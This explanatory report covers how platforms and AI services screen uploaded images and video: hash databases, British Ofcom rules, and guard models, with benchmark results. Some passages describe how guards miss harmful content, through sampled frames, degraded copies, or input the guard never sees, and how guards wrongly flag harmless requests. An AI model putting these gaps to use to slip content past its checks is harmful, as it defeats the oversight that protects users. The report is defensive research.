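The small percentage is less of a problem than the way members arrive at it. Two per cent of 2.4 million is about 48,000 hashes, far more than an audit would need. If an auditor picked 1,000 hashes at random and found that all belonged in the database, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all entries, or about 7,200, were wrong. But the auditor would need to see the original content, which members delete after a time. A sample limited to surviving originals would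 leave out many older entries, including some from the years when Just Security complained about the database.

### British rules on intimate images

British rules require companies to give some explanation of how they use hash databases, but don't open the databases to the public. Ofcom decided on 18 May 2026 to recommend hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, and the measure took effect on 30 September. According to Ofcom's draft code, it applies to services at high risk of such abuse if they mainly carry pornography, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly users in the United Kingdom. It also applies to large services at medium risk. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) extends the measure to large general search engines.

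The measure is a recommendation, so a company may use an alternative, but it must then prove that the alternative is equally effective. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global annual revenue for breaking its legal duties. The measure covers only content that users communicate publicly, not private messages.

Ofcom wants companies to use a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Its draft code calls a hash unverified if nobody had determined that the content was abusive when the hash was added to the database. StopNCII's hashes presumably count as unverified, because nobody there sees the pictures. Under the draft code, a company should review the first upload that matches an unverified hash. It may remove later matches without reviewing each one if it has enough confidence in the technology, but human moderators should still check "an appropriate proportion". Ofcom's *Draft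 guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* recommends checking more when a company uses unverified hashes or sets its system to favour recall.

Reviewing the first match is an efficient way to find bad entries. If somebody has submitted a picture of a company logo, the reviewer sees the mistake the first time the logo matches. But this protects less well against false matches. The first match may be a true copy and the second a lookalike, which a confident company could remove without anybody seeing it.

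Companies should also try to get wrong hashes removed from the databases they use. A harmless perceptual match counts as evidence against the database entry only if the two hashes are identical. This is sensible, because a harmless picture whose hash is merely close to the entry is weak evidence about the picture behind that entry. Even an exact match can mislead, as the ImageNet pair shows, so companies may occasionally get a correct hash removed.

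Under the code, companies should keep a record of their settings. The record has to reflect their share of false positives, but they don't have to publish it. A regulator may therefore learn how often a system is wrong without users and researchers finding out.

Ofcom began checking compliance before the measure took effect. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) concentrates on pornography and messaging services. By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several had blocked British users. Blocking keeps people in Britain from seeing a victim's pictures on those sites, but they remain available everywhere else.

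### Terrorist material and crises

Ofcom has since decided to recommend hash matching for terrorist material too. Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, put the new measures before Parliament on 16 November 2026. According to his *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. They therefore can't apply before mid-January 2027. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), from the British culture department (DCMS), includes a separate new code on detecting previously unidentified child abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using this kind of detection technology against more kinds of harm.

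Lawful copies, such as clips in news reports, are likely to be a bigger problem here than with abuse imagery. A company that removes every match will remove some of these lawful copies.

The day after the announcement, James Baker raised a different objection on the social media server of Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. He expects the measure to reach all file-sharing platforms, including many small ones, which would have to choose between installing matching technology, blocking British users and ignoring the fines (Baker, 2026). The response to the intimate image rules suggests he is right about some of these platforms. Small services may also struggle to get the hashes. StopNCII is looking for more companies to use its database, but GIFCT gives access only to members that have signed an information-sharing agreement. It would help if the rules came with an easier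 way to get terrorist hashes.

Ofcom decided on the crisis measures earlier, in June 2026. It recommended that services prepare a protocol for an "extraordinary situation" that seriously threatens public safety and increases illegal or harmful content. Some services should also have a dedicated channel for the police to contact them. These measures also had to go through Parliament before taking effect. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Ofcom's evidence included the disorder after the 2024 attack in Southport, England. The protocols therefore cover much more than copies of attack videos.

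Each service that follows the British measure has to recognise a crisis itself, without a body like GIFCT's board to declare one. That should help companies outside GIFCT, though services may well start responding at different times. A written protocol would also be useful for settling in advance who may loosen a threshold or suspend human review, and when normal checks resume.

### Minimum standards of accuracy

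Ofcom also has a stronger power, the Technology Notice, which it could not yet use at the start of 2026. A notice requires a particular service to use an approved tool against terrorist content or child sexual abuse. For terrorism it can cover only public content, but for child sexual abuse it can cover private communications too. Ofcom (2026) reports that its consultation on the subject drew more than 800 responses, 782 of them from an Open Rights Group campaign in support of end-to-end encryption.

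A tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy before Ofcom can require it. Under the draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), developers answer questions about their tool, and assessors give each answer 5 points for thorough evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations and 0 for missing or misleading evidence. A tool needs 80 per cent of the available points on performance measurements, at least 40 per cent on each other objective, and 60 per cent on each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The draft sets no maximum false-positive rate.

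If the objective on performance measurements had five questions, a developer could score zero on one and still pass. On an objective such as resistance to deliberate manipulation, two excellent answers out of five would be enough if the developer earned the missing points elsewhere under robustness. Ofcom also rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The draft standards therefore mainly test how well a developer has measured and documented its tool. An independent test on files the developer had never seen would be stronger evidence, but it would be hard to arrange because few people may lawfully hold the material.

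A reasonable argument against setting a single maximum false-positive rate is that one in 100,000 would be excellent on a small service full of banned material and poor on a huge one with hardly any. But without a maximum, the word "accuracy" in the title implies more than the scoring guarantees.

The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. This allowed Ofcom to start developing an accreditation scheme, which it needs before it can order a service to use a specific tool. Before it issues any notice, Ofcom must also get a report from an independent expert, warn the company and consider how common the banned material is on the company's service. If Ofcom knew how common the material was, it could use a tool's recall and false-positive rate to estimate how many of the tool's flags would be wrong.

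## How do AI services inspect images and video before the model answers?

AI companies check uploads against the same kinds of hash lists as social platforms, but most of what people send to a chatbot has never been on such a list, so hash matching is only one of several checks. Suppose a user photographs a bruised arm and asks whether to see a doctor. The service can compare the photo with known abuse images, run a classifier or guard model on the photo and the question, rely on the main model to refuse if necessary, check the answer before the user sees it, and later review the account's requests. Some of these checks may well run at the same time.

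### From upload to answer

Hash matching helps against people who upload child abuse imagery that is already circulating and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail, though it doesn't help with the bruise photo. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), hash matching and a classifier for new material detect such uploads and keep the model from complying. The company then bans the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects these reports in the United States.

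A more general check covers subjects such as violence and self-harm. OpenAI offers one free to other developers, who can send it text or pictures. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, six of which cover images: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. For each category, the developer receives a yes-or-no flag, a score and a note of whether the text or the picture triggered it.

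The violence category includes physical injury, so the bruise photo could easily get a high score. An app that blocked everything flagged for violence would then turn away someone with a medical question. The category for sexual content involving minors covers only text, so a developer who wants to detect images of child sexual abuse needs another tool.

If the upload gets through, the main model reads the photo and question and may still refuse, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. Models have recently become better at this, at least for some kinds of request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests weren't about pictures, though. *V-DEAL* (2026) found that models refused less reliably when the harmful part of a request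 was in a video and the question itself sounded harmless.

Checks on the output are particularly important when the model makes pictures. In ChatGPT's image generator, a separate safety model checks all text and images entering the tool and blocks generation if anything breaks the rules. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the same model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The chat model can also refuse a request before it reaches the image generator, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes for the previous version.

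Account-level review is slower but can use more evidence. A hundred requests about how to injure somebody without leaving marks are much stronger evidence of misuse than one photo of a bruise. OpenAI applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of violations, most of them probably unrelated to images. Users appealed 398,000 times and won 42,000 of those appeals, or about 11 per cent, up from about 3 per cent in the previous six months. The error rate for bans could be higher or lower than either figure, because most banned users never appeal.

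### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Both companies have publicly confirmed some version of every layer:

| Layer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching for known abuse imagery | Yes, with hashes from its own staff and from Thorn | Yes, on its own services |
| Classifier for new abuse imagery | Yes | Yes, on its own services |
| General classifiers on requests | Yes, for text, images and sound | Yes |
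| Main model | Trained to refuse | Trained to answer apparent requests for abuse material with prevention messages |
| Check on output | Yes, for generated images | Yes, classifiers on the model's answers |
| Action against accounts | Warnings, pauses and bans | Warnings, suspensions and bans |

Thorn is an American charity that makes child-protection software. OpenAI also uses blocklists from the IWF, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI said it checks image uploads in all its products against hashes from Take It Down, NCMEC's scheme for nude pictures of people under 18. Business customers that meet strict conditions can get an exemption.

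Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that hash matching found 859 images between April 2024 and March 2025, and said the company was still looking for suitable technology to detect new abuse imagery. By the first half of 2026, the company had a classifier for this. It sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in those six months, of which 12,614 came from hash matching, 2,018 from the classifier and 193 from other signs of abuse, such as grooming. (These three figures add up to 254 fewer than the total, and the company gives no reason.) The earlier figure counts images and the later one counts reports, so they don't show how fast the problem grew.

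Hash matching accounted for 84 per cent of the reports, even though it can't recognise anything new. People who upload abuse imagery to a chatbot may mostly upload files that have been circulating for years, or the classifier may miss much of the new material. Both are probably true, but a company can't count the files its classifier misses.

The layers also depend on where a person uses the model, so two apps built on the same model can differ a lot in what they catch. Anthropic runs hash matching on its own services, while the partners that offer Claude on other platforms do their own screening. A small company that builds an app on one of these models may have to add checks itself. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* suggests detection tools for apps that let users upload pictures. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends PDQ, YouTube's video-matching service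 and an IWF service that eligible small firms can install without much technical knowledge. Some AI video companies already do this. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the company scans everything users provide with hashes of known abuse material and a classifier for new material.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Developers usually make a guard model by taking a language model that can also read images and training it further to judge content instead of answering questions about it. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a typical design, in which the guard receives a written policy and any combination of the user's text, images, video and sound. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the category of any violation, and a short written explanation.

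The policy is ordinary text, for example a list of banned subjects with a definition and some exceptions for each. If a guard can follow a new policy, an operator can change a rule by rewriting a paragraph instead of retraining a classifier. OpenAI describes such a guard in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, but warns that a classifier trained for the purpose may still do better on complex risks.

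To read a picture, the model first divides it into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a token, which is also how it represents pieces of words. It can then process the picture, the question and the policy as one long sequence, whereas hash matching doesn't use the question.

Guards sample frames from a video because processing every frame would take far too many tokens. If a model turns each picture into 256 tokens, one minute of video at 30 frames a second comes to 460,800 tokens. Sampling one frame a second reduces that to a manageable 15,360, but the guard doesn't check the other 29 frames in each second. Many guards can't accept video. When *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) compared current guards on requests that combined text with a video, the image guards received only the text.

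The decision to block content depends on a threshold. Before a guard writes its verdict, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. If "unsafe" gets 0.3 and "safe" gets 0.7, it writes "safe", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. An operator with access to the probabilities could instead block anything above 0.2. OpenAI's free moderation tool returns a score for each category, so a medical app could allow content with high violence scores while a children's app blocked content with low ones. Thresholds are harder to adjust in guards that write their reasons first, because the reasoning has usually already determined the verdict.

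Written reasons also take time, because the model produces them one token after another while the user waits. OpenAI says its policy-reading guard is slow and expensive to run on everything, so smaller classifiers pick out the content it should assess. In some cases the guard runs in the background, so the user gets an answer sooner but before the check is finished, and OpenAI steps in afterwards if the guard finds a problem.

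### Guards for images

Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma 2 were obvious examples of open image guards in 2025, but newer guards have outperformed at least Llama Guard 4. *SingGuard* (2026) introduced a guard with versions of two, four and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It compared them with older guards on six sets of test images covering nudity, violence, weapons, crime scenes, hateful memes and a mixture of unsafe content. The guards received only the images, with no accompanying question.

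The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard with 90 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall has an F1 of 0.64, and a perfect guard scores 1. The four-billion-parameter SingGuard averaged 0.914, and the other two sizes scored almost as high. The best older open guard averaged 0.857, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.779. Llama Guard 4 scored well below 0.7 on most of the collections, and its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision, scored only 0.19 on violence.

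Part of the reason is probably training data. *ProGuard* (2025) notes that the categories and examples used for guards such as Llama Guard 4 lean towards text. SingGuard's developers responded by training on a balanced set of images as well as on combined images and text. But the test was also a little unfair to the older guards and to Gemini. A guard built to judge requests may have no reason to flag a photograph of a gun with no question attached, and a guard can get a low F1 just because its policy differs from the one used to label the test data.

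Two other open guards had very different results, although their developers started from the same general-purpose model. For *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 181,000 examples of text, images, video and sound. They first trained the model to imitate written reasoning that ends in a verdict, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and discourage long-winded reasoning. The other guard, OmniGuard, also gives reasons.

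Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the larger version of each, along with 13 other models, in *Omni-UBench*. When harmful pictures came with harmless text, GuardReasoner-Omni flagged nearly all of them and OmniGuard flagged 71 per cent. On a standard test of harmless, general questions about pictures, GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 21 per cent and OmniGuard flagged 3 per cent. A service that used GuardReasoner-Omni to block requests automatically would reject about one in five ordinary questions like these.

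### SafeLens, a guard for video

SafeWatch was for some time the best-known open video guard. Its developers used automated tools to label about two million videos, of which only 6.5 per cent are public. In *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found a number of wrong labels in a random sample and built a new guard using only the higher-quality part of the public data.

To find the better public videos, they trained a model on the public set and estimated how each video affected the model's judgement of 644 separate real videos. They dropped any training video that made the model worse at recognising that video's category, or worse overall. This left 48,337 clips averaging 22 seconds. About a third are safe, and the rest are divided into sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extreme content.

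SafeLens works in two stages. It samples at most one frame a second, and a fairly small model with two billion parameters processes the frames together with the policy. In the first stage, a very small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activity and gives a probability for each of the seven categories. OpenAI added classifiers of this general type to GPT-5.6, where they read the main model's internal activity to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

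If the probe gives its top category a probability of at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that answer. Otherwise, in the second stage, another model captions each sampled frame. The main guard then processes the frames again with the captions and the probe's scores, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. In one example, the guard classified a video of a woman dancing in a revealing dress as sexual content when it had only the frames. When it also had captions mentioning a piano, chairs and a rehearsal room, it correctly classified the video as safe.

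The 0.9 here is a threshold for asking the slower stage, and it decides the cost. The probe takes about 0.04 seconds on a fast graphics processor, and the second stage about five seconds. The average delay is roughly

0.04 seconds + share sent to the second stage × 5 seconds

About a third of the 644 real videos went to the second stage, which gives an average of 1.7 seconds, in agreement with the measured time. With the threshold lowered to 0.6, only 7 per cent went on and the average fell to 0.41 seconds.

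| Threshold | Settled by the probe | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 95% |

Nahin and colleagues recommend 0.9 as the cautious choice because the probe is then rarely wrong when it decides a case alone. But the whole system's accuracy stayed at 82 to 83 per cent between 0.6 and 0.9, evidently because the second stage has trouble with many of the same videos. At 0.9 the average delay is about four times as long, and one user in three waits around five seconds.

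The researchers ran the final test on 535 AI-generated clips that were not used in training and averaged about six seconds in length. The guard's answer counted as correct only if it chose the right category out of seven, and the average score weights every category equally.

| Model | Average accuracy | Safe videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 77% | 21% |
| SafeLens, probe only | 73% | 12% |
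| SafeWatch-8B | 60% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 12% |

SafeLens leads by a wide margin, but the margin overstates its advantage for a service that only has to decide whether to let a video through. The table counts a violent clip labelled "extreme" as an error, although a guard would block the clip under either label. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also had no exposure to how SafeWatch's labelers distinguish the categories, which makes a big difference. SafeLens's underlying model recognised 3 per cent of the misinformation clips before any training on SafeWatch data and 85 per cent after ordinary training on it.

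SafeLens also wrongly flags safe videos more than twice as often as SafeWatch. There were only 145 safe videos, so this is about 30 mistakes against 13. The extra reasoning seems to make the guard flag more safe videos, since the probe alone flagged only 12 per cent of them. A service that mainly wants to avoid annoying users with wrong flags might do better with the probe alone, which also returns a result in a fraction of a second.

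### Harmless videos that guards flag

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest current evidence. Their *Omni-UBench* has nearly 184,000 test items from 37 sources. About 22 per cent of the items are harmless, and over half of all items are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models that accept text, pictures and sound. They tested 13 of the 15 on video.

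In these results from the ordinary video tests, a good guard has a high number in the first column and low numbers in the other two:

| Model | Harmful videos flagged | Harmless videos flagged | Harmless videos with suspicious wording flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 100% | 47% | 29% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 72% | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 14% | 59% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 2% | 13% |

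For the last column, the researchers replaced the normal questions about harmless videos with phrases common in attempts to misuse a model, such as a request for instructions for whatever the video shows. Somebody who films a slipped bicycle chain and asks for step-by-step instructions would use much the same words for a good reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than half of these videos, so it apparently reacted strongly to the phrasing. GuardReasoner-Omni flagged fewer videos than with normal questions, which suggests that something else triggers its flags.

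MiMo-V2.5, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, had the best overall score even though it wasn't trained specifically as a guard. But it has 311 billion parameters, compared with OmniGuard's seven billion, so running it on every upload would cost much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind Google's current models, so today's best general-purpose models may do better than the ones tested.

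One test in the benchmark replaces harmful pictures with blank ones and harmful recordings with silence, to check whether a guard is responding to the content at all. One small general-purpose model still called 99 per cent of the blank pictures unsafe. Its recall alone would have made it look like a decent guard, because it caught most of the harmful items in the other tests, but it also flagged 93 per cent of the harmless picture questions.

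Further training can make this worse. Wang and colleagues trained three general-purpose models to act as guards. All three caught more harmful requests, but two became less reliable on harmless and blank inputs. On a 100-point scale, one of those two gained 6 points on ordinary harmful requests and lost 12 on reliability, and the other gained 17 and lost 31. The third improved on both.

Models still perform worst on video. In one set of tests that turned harmful requests into different media, they caught an average of 89 per cent of requests presented as pictures and 42 per cent of those presented as videos without text. Those videos were made artificially for the test. On SafeWatch's more natural clips the average F1 was 0.84, so the models are much better at recognising unsafe footage than one would expect from the 42 per cent figure. Wang and colleagues conclude that what guards learn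 from one collection of unsafe videos doesn't carry over well to another.

The choice of harmless videos matters just as much. OmniGuard-7B wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the harmless videos in *Omni-UBench*, but 15 per cent of the AI-generated safe clips and 25 per cent of the real ones in the SafeLens tests. *Omni-UBench* took its harmless videos from a general collection of questions about videos. SafeWatch's harmless clips include some filed under an unsafe category, presumably because they look somewhat like the unsafe clips in that category.

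Everyday requests are easier still. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard for multimodal models, reports that the guard blocked an average of between 0.11 and 0.60 per cent of harmless requests with images or other media. Its error rates were between 6 and 15 per cent on text prompts chosen because they sound dangerous but aren't. A false-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless requests used to measure it.

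Even at the low rates, a service that received ten million harmless uploads a day would wrongly block between 11,000 and 60,000 of them. This may be acceptable if the person only sees a refusal and can rephrase the question, but a classifier that makes this many errors would be a very poor basis for banning accounts or reporting people to the authorities. For child safety, OpenAI has human experts review what its classifiers flag.

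### Guards that outsiders can't test

Researchers can download OmniGuard or GuardReasoner-Omni, run them on any files and publish the mistakes, but they can't do this with the guards inside ChatGPT or Claude. When researchers test GPT-5.4 or Gemini as a guard, they give the general model a policy and ask for a verdict. This shows how well the model can judge a video, but not what the company's own filters would have done with it. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim is about the main model's behaviour, and an outsider who gets a refusal often can't tell which layer it came from.

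Anyone can test OpenAI's free moderation tool by sending it images and comparing its verdicts with their own, but the company's published accuracy scores for the tool cover only text.

Developers have been most secretive about classifiers that look for new child abuse imagery. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five on the market. Among those that platforms have disclosed, Thorn's and Google's are by far the most common. In November 2026 OpenAI announced its own in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, and vetted organisations can use it for free. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document describing how developers built and tested a model. It covers accuracy, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great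 Step Forward for Child Safety*, called this a rare move in a field with very little transparency.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, its new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 with about 200 abusive among them, and precision would rise from 20 to 38 per cent. That would spare reviewers a lot of unnecessary work and many innocent users a false flag. But the estimate does not measure how many abusive images both tools miss.

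Three companies tried the classifier before its release. At fal, which hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse imagery. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations. These results are encouraging, but they measure different things and can't be combined into one error rate.

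OpenAI introduced a milder penalty at the same time. When people look for abuse material, ChatGPT now interrupts them with a warning and an offer of help, deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can still lead to a ban or a report to the authorities.

Independent researchers would find it hard to check these classifiers even if every company published the full model. OpenAI points out that American law forbids testing AI models with child abuse imagery, even simulated imagery. It supports a bill in New York State to protect companies that do this testing responsibly.

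## Which lessons carry over to AI input guards?

The history of altered copies on social platforms suggests six lessons for people who build input guards. Companies rarely let outsiders test the guards inside their products, so most of the evidence about AI guards comes from open ones and from general-purpose models that researchers used as guards.

### Giving the guard what the model gets

After the Christchurch attack, Facebook's sound matching found filmed copies that its picture matching had missed. Every automated check reduces a file before examining it, so a social platform's check works with less than a viewer gets. In an AI service, the main model also processes a reduced version of the upload, which can differ from the guard's version. If the guard gets eight frames and a transcript while the model gets 60 frames and the soundtrack, the model can respond to something the guard never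 examined.

Builders often shorten the input to save money. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), a test of models that judge whether videos are suitable for advertisers, used only the opening part of each video, a transcript, and the frames where the shot changes, because taking a frame every second had produced too many near-identical pictures. Such cuts probably lose little on most videos, but *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that sample few frames can miss brief harmful passages. It recommends better sampling and separate checks on single frames. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) reports a similar problem for text, where a small guard may examine less of a long input than the model it protects.

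The most useful measurements come from an audit of what TikTok shows to users of different ages. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, had native speakers label 300 videos from France, Italy and Sweden as harmful or not. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same videos in three forms and measured its agreement with the labels using Cohen's kappa:

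κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Gemini scored 0.17 with only the caption and a transcript, 0.38 with the video file, and 0.42 with eight frames plus the caption and transcript. If people and the model each call half the videos harmful, a kappa of 0.42 means they agree on 71 per cent of them, so even the best version was far from reliable.

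The difference between 0.38 and 0.42 is too small to mean much with 300 videos, and the eight frames came with extra text. But on 5,108 further videos, the model's verdict on the full video differed from its verdict on the frames and text roughly one time in six (a kappa of 0.61). It flagged more nudity and graphic content when it had the whole video, and more harassment when it had frames and text. A guard that gets eight frames is therefore a poor substitute for a check on the full video, even if both are about equally accurate overall.

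A few frames are often enough for a model to identify harm that is plainly visible. In *HarmVideoBench*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models multiple-choice questions about harmful videos, giving them 12 frames and a transcript from each. On questions about what could be seen or heard, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for trained people.

Harm that depends on the order of events is harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues, who built GuardReasoner-Omni, argue that a guard that judges frames one at a time can miss a dangerous tutorial whose steps each look harmless, and that a transcript loses a speaker's tone. On three collections of videos without accompanying text, Llama Guard 4, which was built for text and still images, had F1 scores of 0.08, 0.19 and 0.28. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 0.90, 0.96 and 0.69, though other researchers found that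 it also flags many harmless videos.

A model that accepts the full input can still perform poorly. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that takes video and sound directly, scored almost zero on the same three collections. GuardReasoner-Omni caught nearly all harmful requests read aloud, but its F1 was 0.45 on a collection of toxic speech.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, tested videos that are harmful only as a whole, such as a racist comparison made by cutting between two innocent scenes. People who watched such videos in full called 96 per cent of them harmful, while others who saw only the separate scenes, in shuffled order, called 2.5 per cent harmful. The strongest of more than 30 models recognised fewer than 45 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, recognised 18 per cent without help and 44 per cent with a list of the kinds of harm to look for.

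The lesson therefore carries over strongly, because a guard can't be relied on to catch what it never received. It is only a minimum requirement, though, since the guard may still misunderstand its input. The simplest remedy is to prepare each upload once and send the same frames, at the same size and with the same sound, to both the guard and the model. The computation needed to read an input grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in a model, so a guard one fiftieth the size of the main model adds about 2 per cent to that computation. Replacing a guard that can't accept video or sound may cost more than running the new one.

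Saffari and Pierri's bill gives an idea of what a guard rented from another company costs. They spent about $50 to have some 6,000 short videos judged both as eight frames and as full video, and the full video cost about twice as much per call. That is very roughly $2,700 per million videos for the frames and $5,500 for the full video.

A probe that reads the main model's internal activity, like the ones OpenAI added to GPT-5.6, avoids the mismatch because it works from whatever the model received. Only a company with access to the model's internals can install one. Other operators could limit the model to the frames the guard has checked, which saves computation but worsens answers about long videos.

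### Testing with worn files

Many variants of the Christchurch video came from people who filmed a screen without trying to evade detection. People also send chatbots screenshots, forwarded pictures and photographs of monitors. Perceptual hashes work well on compressed copies but much less well when the framing changes. The evidence on guards is indirect and comes mostly from detectors of AI-generated images. Those detectors have a harder task than guards because they rely on faint traces that compression can remove, while a gun or a wound usually stays visible in a poor copy.

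*MAD-Guard* (2026) presents a detector of this kind, despite its name, and compares detectors on 1,940 images before and after compression, resizing and blurring. An older detector's average accuracy fell from 74 to 61 per cent, and the new one's from 96 to 94. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports on two detectors that were almost equally accurate on lightly compressed images, at 91 and 93 per cent. Under heavy compression, the first fell to 75 per cent and the second only to 90. A builder who tested them only on lightly compressed images would have had little reason to prefer either.

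Guards probably lose less accuracy to compression than the weaker detectors do. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measured how compression affects two general-purpose vision networks when they sort photographs by subject. One lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost 2.0. Guards often use networks of this general type to process pictures. If a guard's recall fell by the same amount, a service that received 10,000 harmful pictures would miss another 200 to 330.

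These figures don't cover screenshots or filmed screens, where results are likely to be worse. If a model divides every image into 256 patches, a photograph that fills a tenth of a screenshot takes up only about 26 of them.

AI input guards have an advantage over video platforms, because a picture too poor for the guard to read may also be of little use to the main model. On a platform, people can follow a blurred copy of an attack video that no hash recognises, so the copy still does harm. But main models are usually larger than guards and often get the picture at a higher resolution, so they will be able to read some pictures that guards can't.

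On balance, the parallel is fairly weak for compression and probably stronger for changes of framing, though someone needs to test this on actual guards. A builder could take a mix of 5,000 harmful and harmless files, make five degraded copies of each, and run all 30,000 files through the guard. At five seconds per file, about the time the slow stage of SafeLens takes, this would take one processor about 42 hours. The builder should count how many verdicts change in each direction, because an overall score can stay the same while the guard misses more harmful files and flags fewer harmless ones.

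The obvious next step is to train on degraded copies as well, and the hash researchers' experience suggests checking how this affects precision. For child abuse imagery, only the few organisations that may lawfully hold the files can do this training and checking.

### Combining checks that fail differently

Sound matching helped Facebook because filming a screen damages the picture more than the soundtrack. A second check is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from those of the first. Suppose two guards each miss 20 per cent of harmful uploads, and the service blocks anything that either one flags. The share that gets past both is

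m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each guard misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 4 per cent get through. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 12 per cent, and if both guards always miss the same uploads it is still 20 per cent. The false flags add up too. Two guards that each wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless uploads will together flag nearly 4 per cent, unless their false flags overlap.

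Two stages of one system can make many of the same mistakes, and the stages of SafeLens, the guard by Nahin and colleagues, seem to do so. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) found that existing defences for multimodal models each cover some kinds of input well and others poorly. Combining defences should help most in that situation.

Even repeating one check can help a little if the input changes between runs. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful videos of teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai, ran a classifier on each video several times with different numbers of frames. Treating a video as harmful if any run flagged it gave the best recall, up to 97 per cent, and the best F1, 0.94. The study reports a false-positive rate of 4.3 per cent. That may be fine for researchers looking for examples, but a service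 with ten million harmless uploads a day would wrongly flag 430,000 of them.

An AI service has more varied signals than a platform that checks only the file, because it also has the user's question, the model's draft answer and the account's earlier requests. A hash match, a guard's verdict on the question and a pattern of similar requests over several weeks are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The lesson therefore carries over well, and AI companies may be able to apply it more fully than the platforms did.

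When two checks disagree, an operator can also send the input to a slower guard or a person instead of blocking everything that either one flags. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes treating disagreement between two safety classifiers as a warning sign. Before adding a second guard, a builder should run both on the same labelled files and count how many harmful ones get past both. A cheap check with mediocre accuracy may be worth adding if it catches what the main guard misses.

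In Saffari and Pierri's audit, the model provider's own safety filter refused to process 1.1 per cent of the TikTok videos. Those videos received no verdict, so the audit undercounted the most explicit material. A service that rents a general-purpose model as its guard could have the same problem. It should treat a refusal as a reason to check the upload more closely, and should never let the upload through just because no verdict came back.

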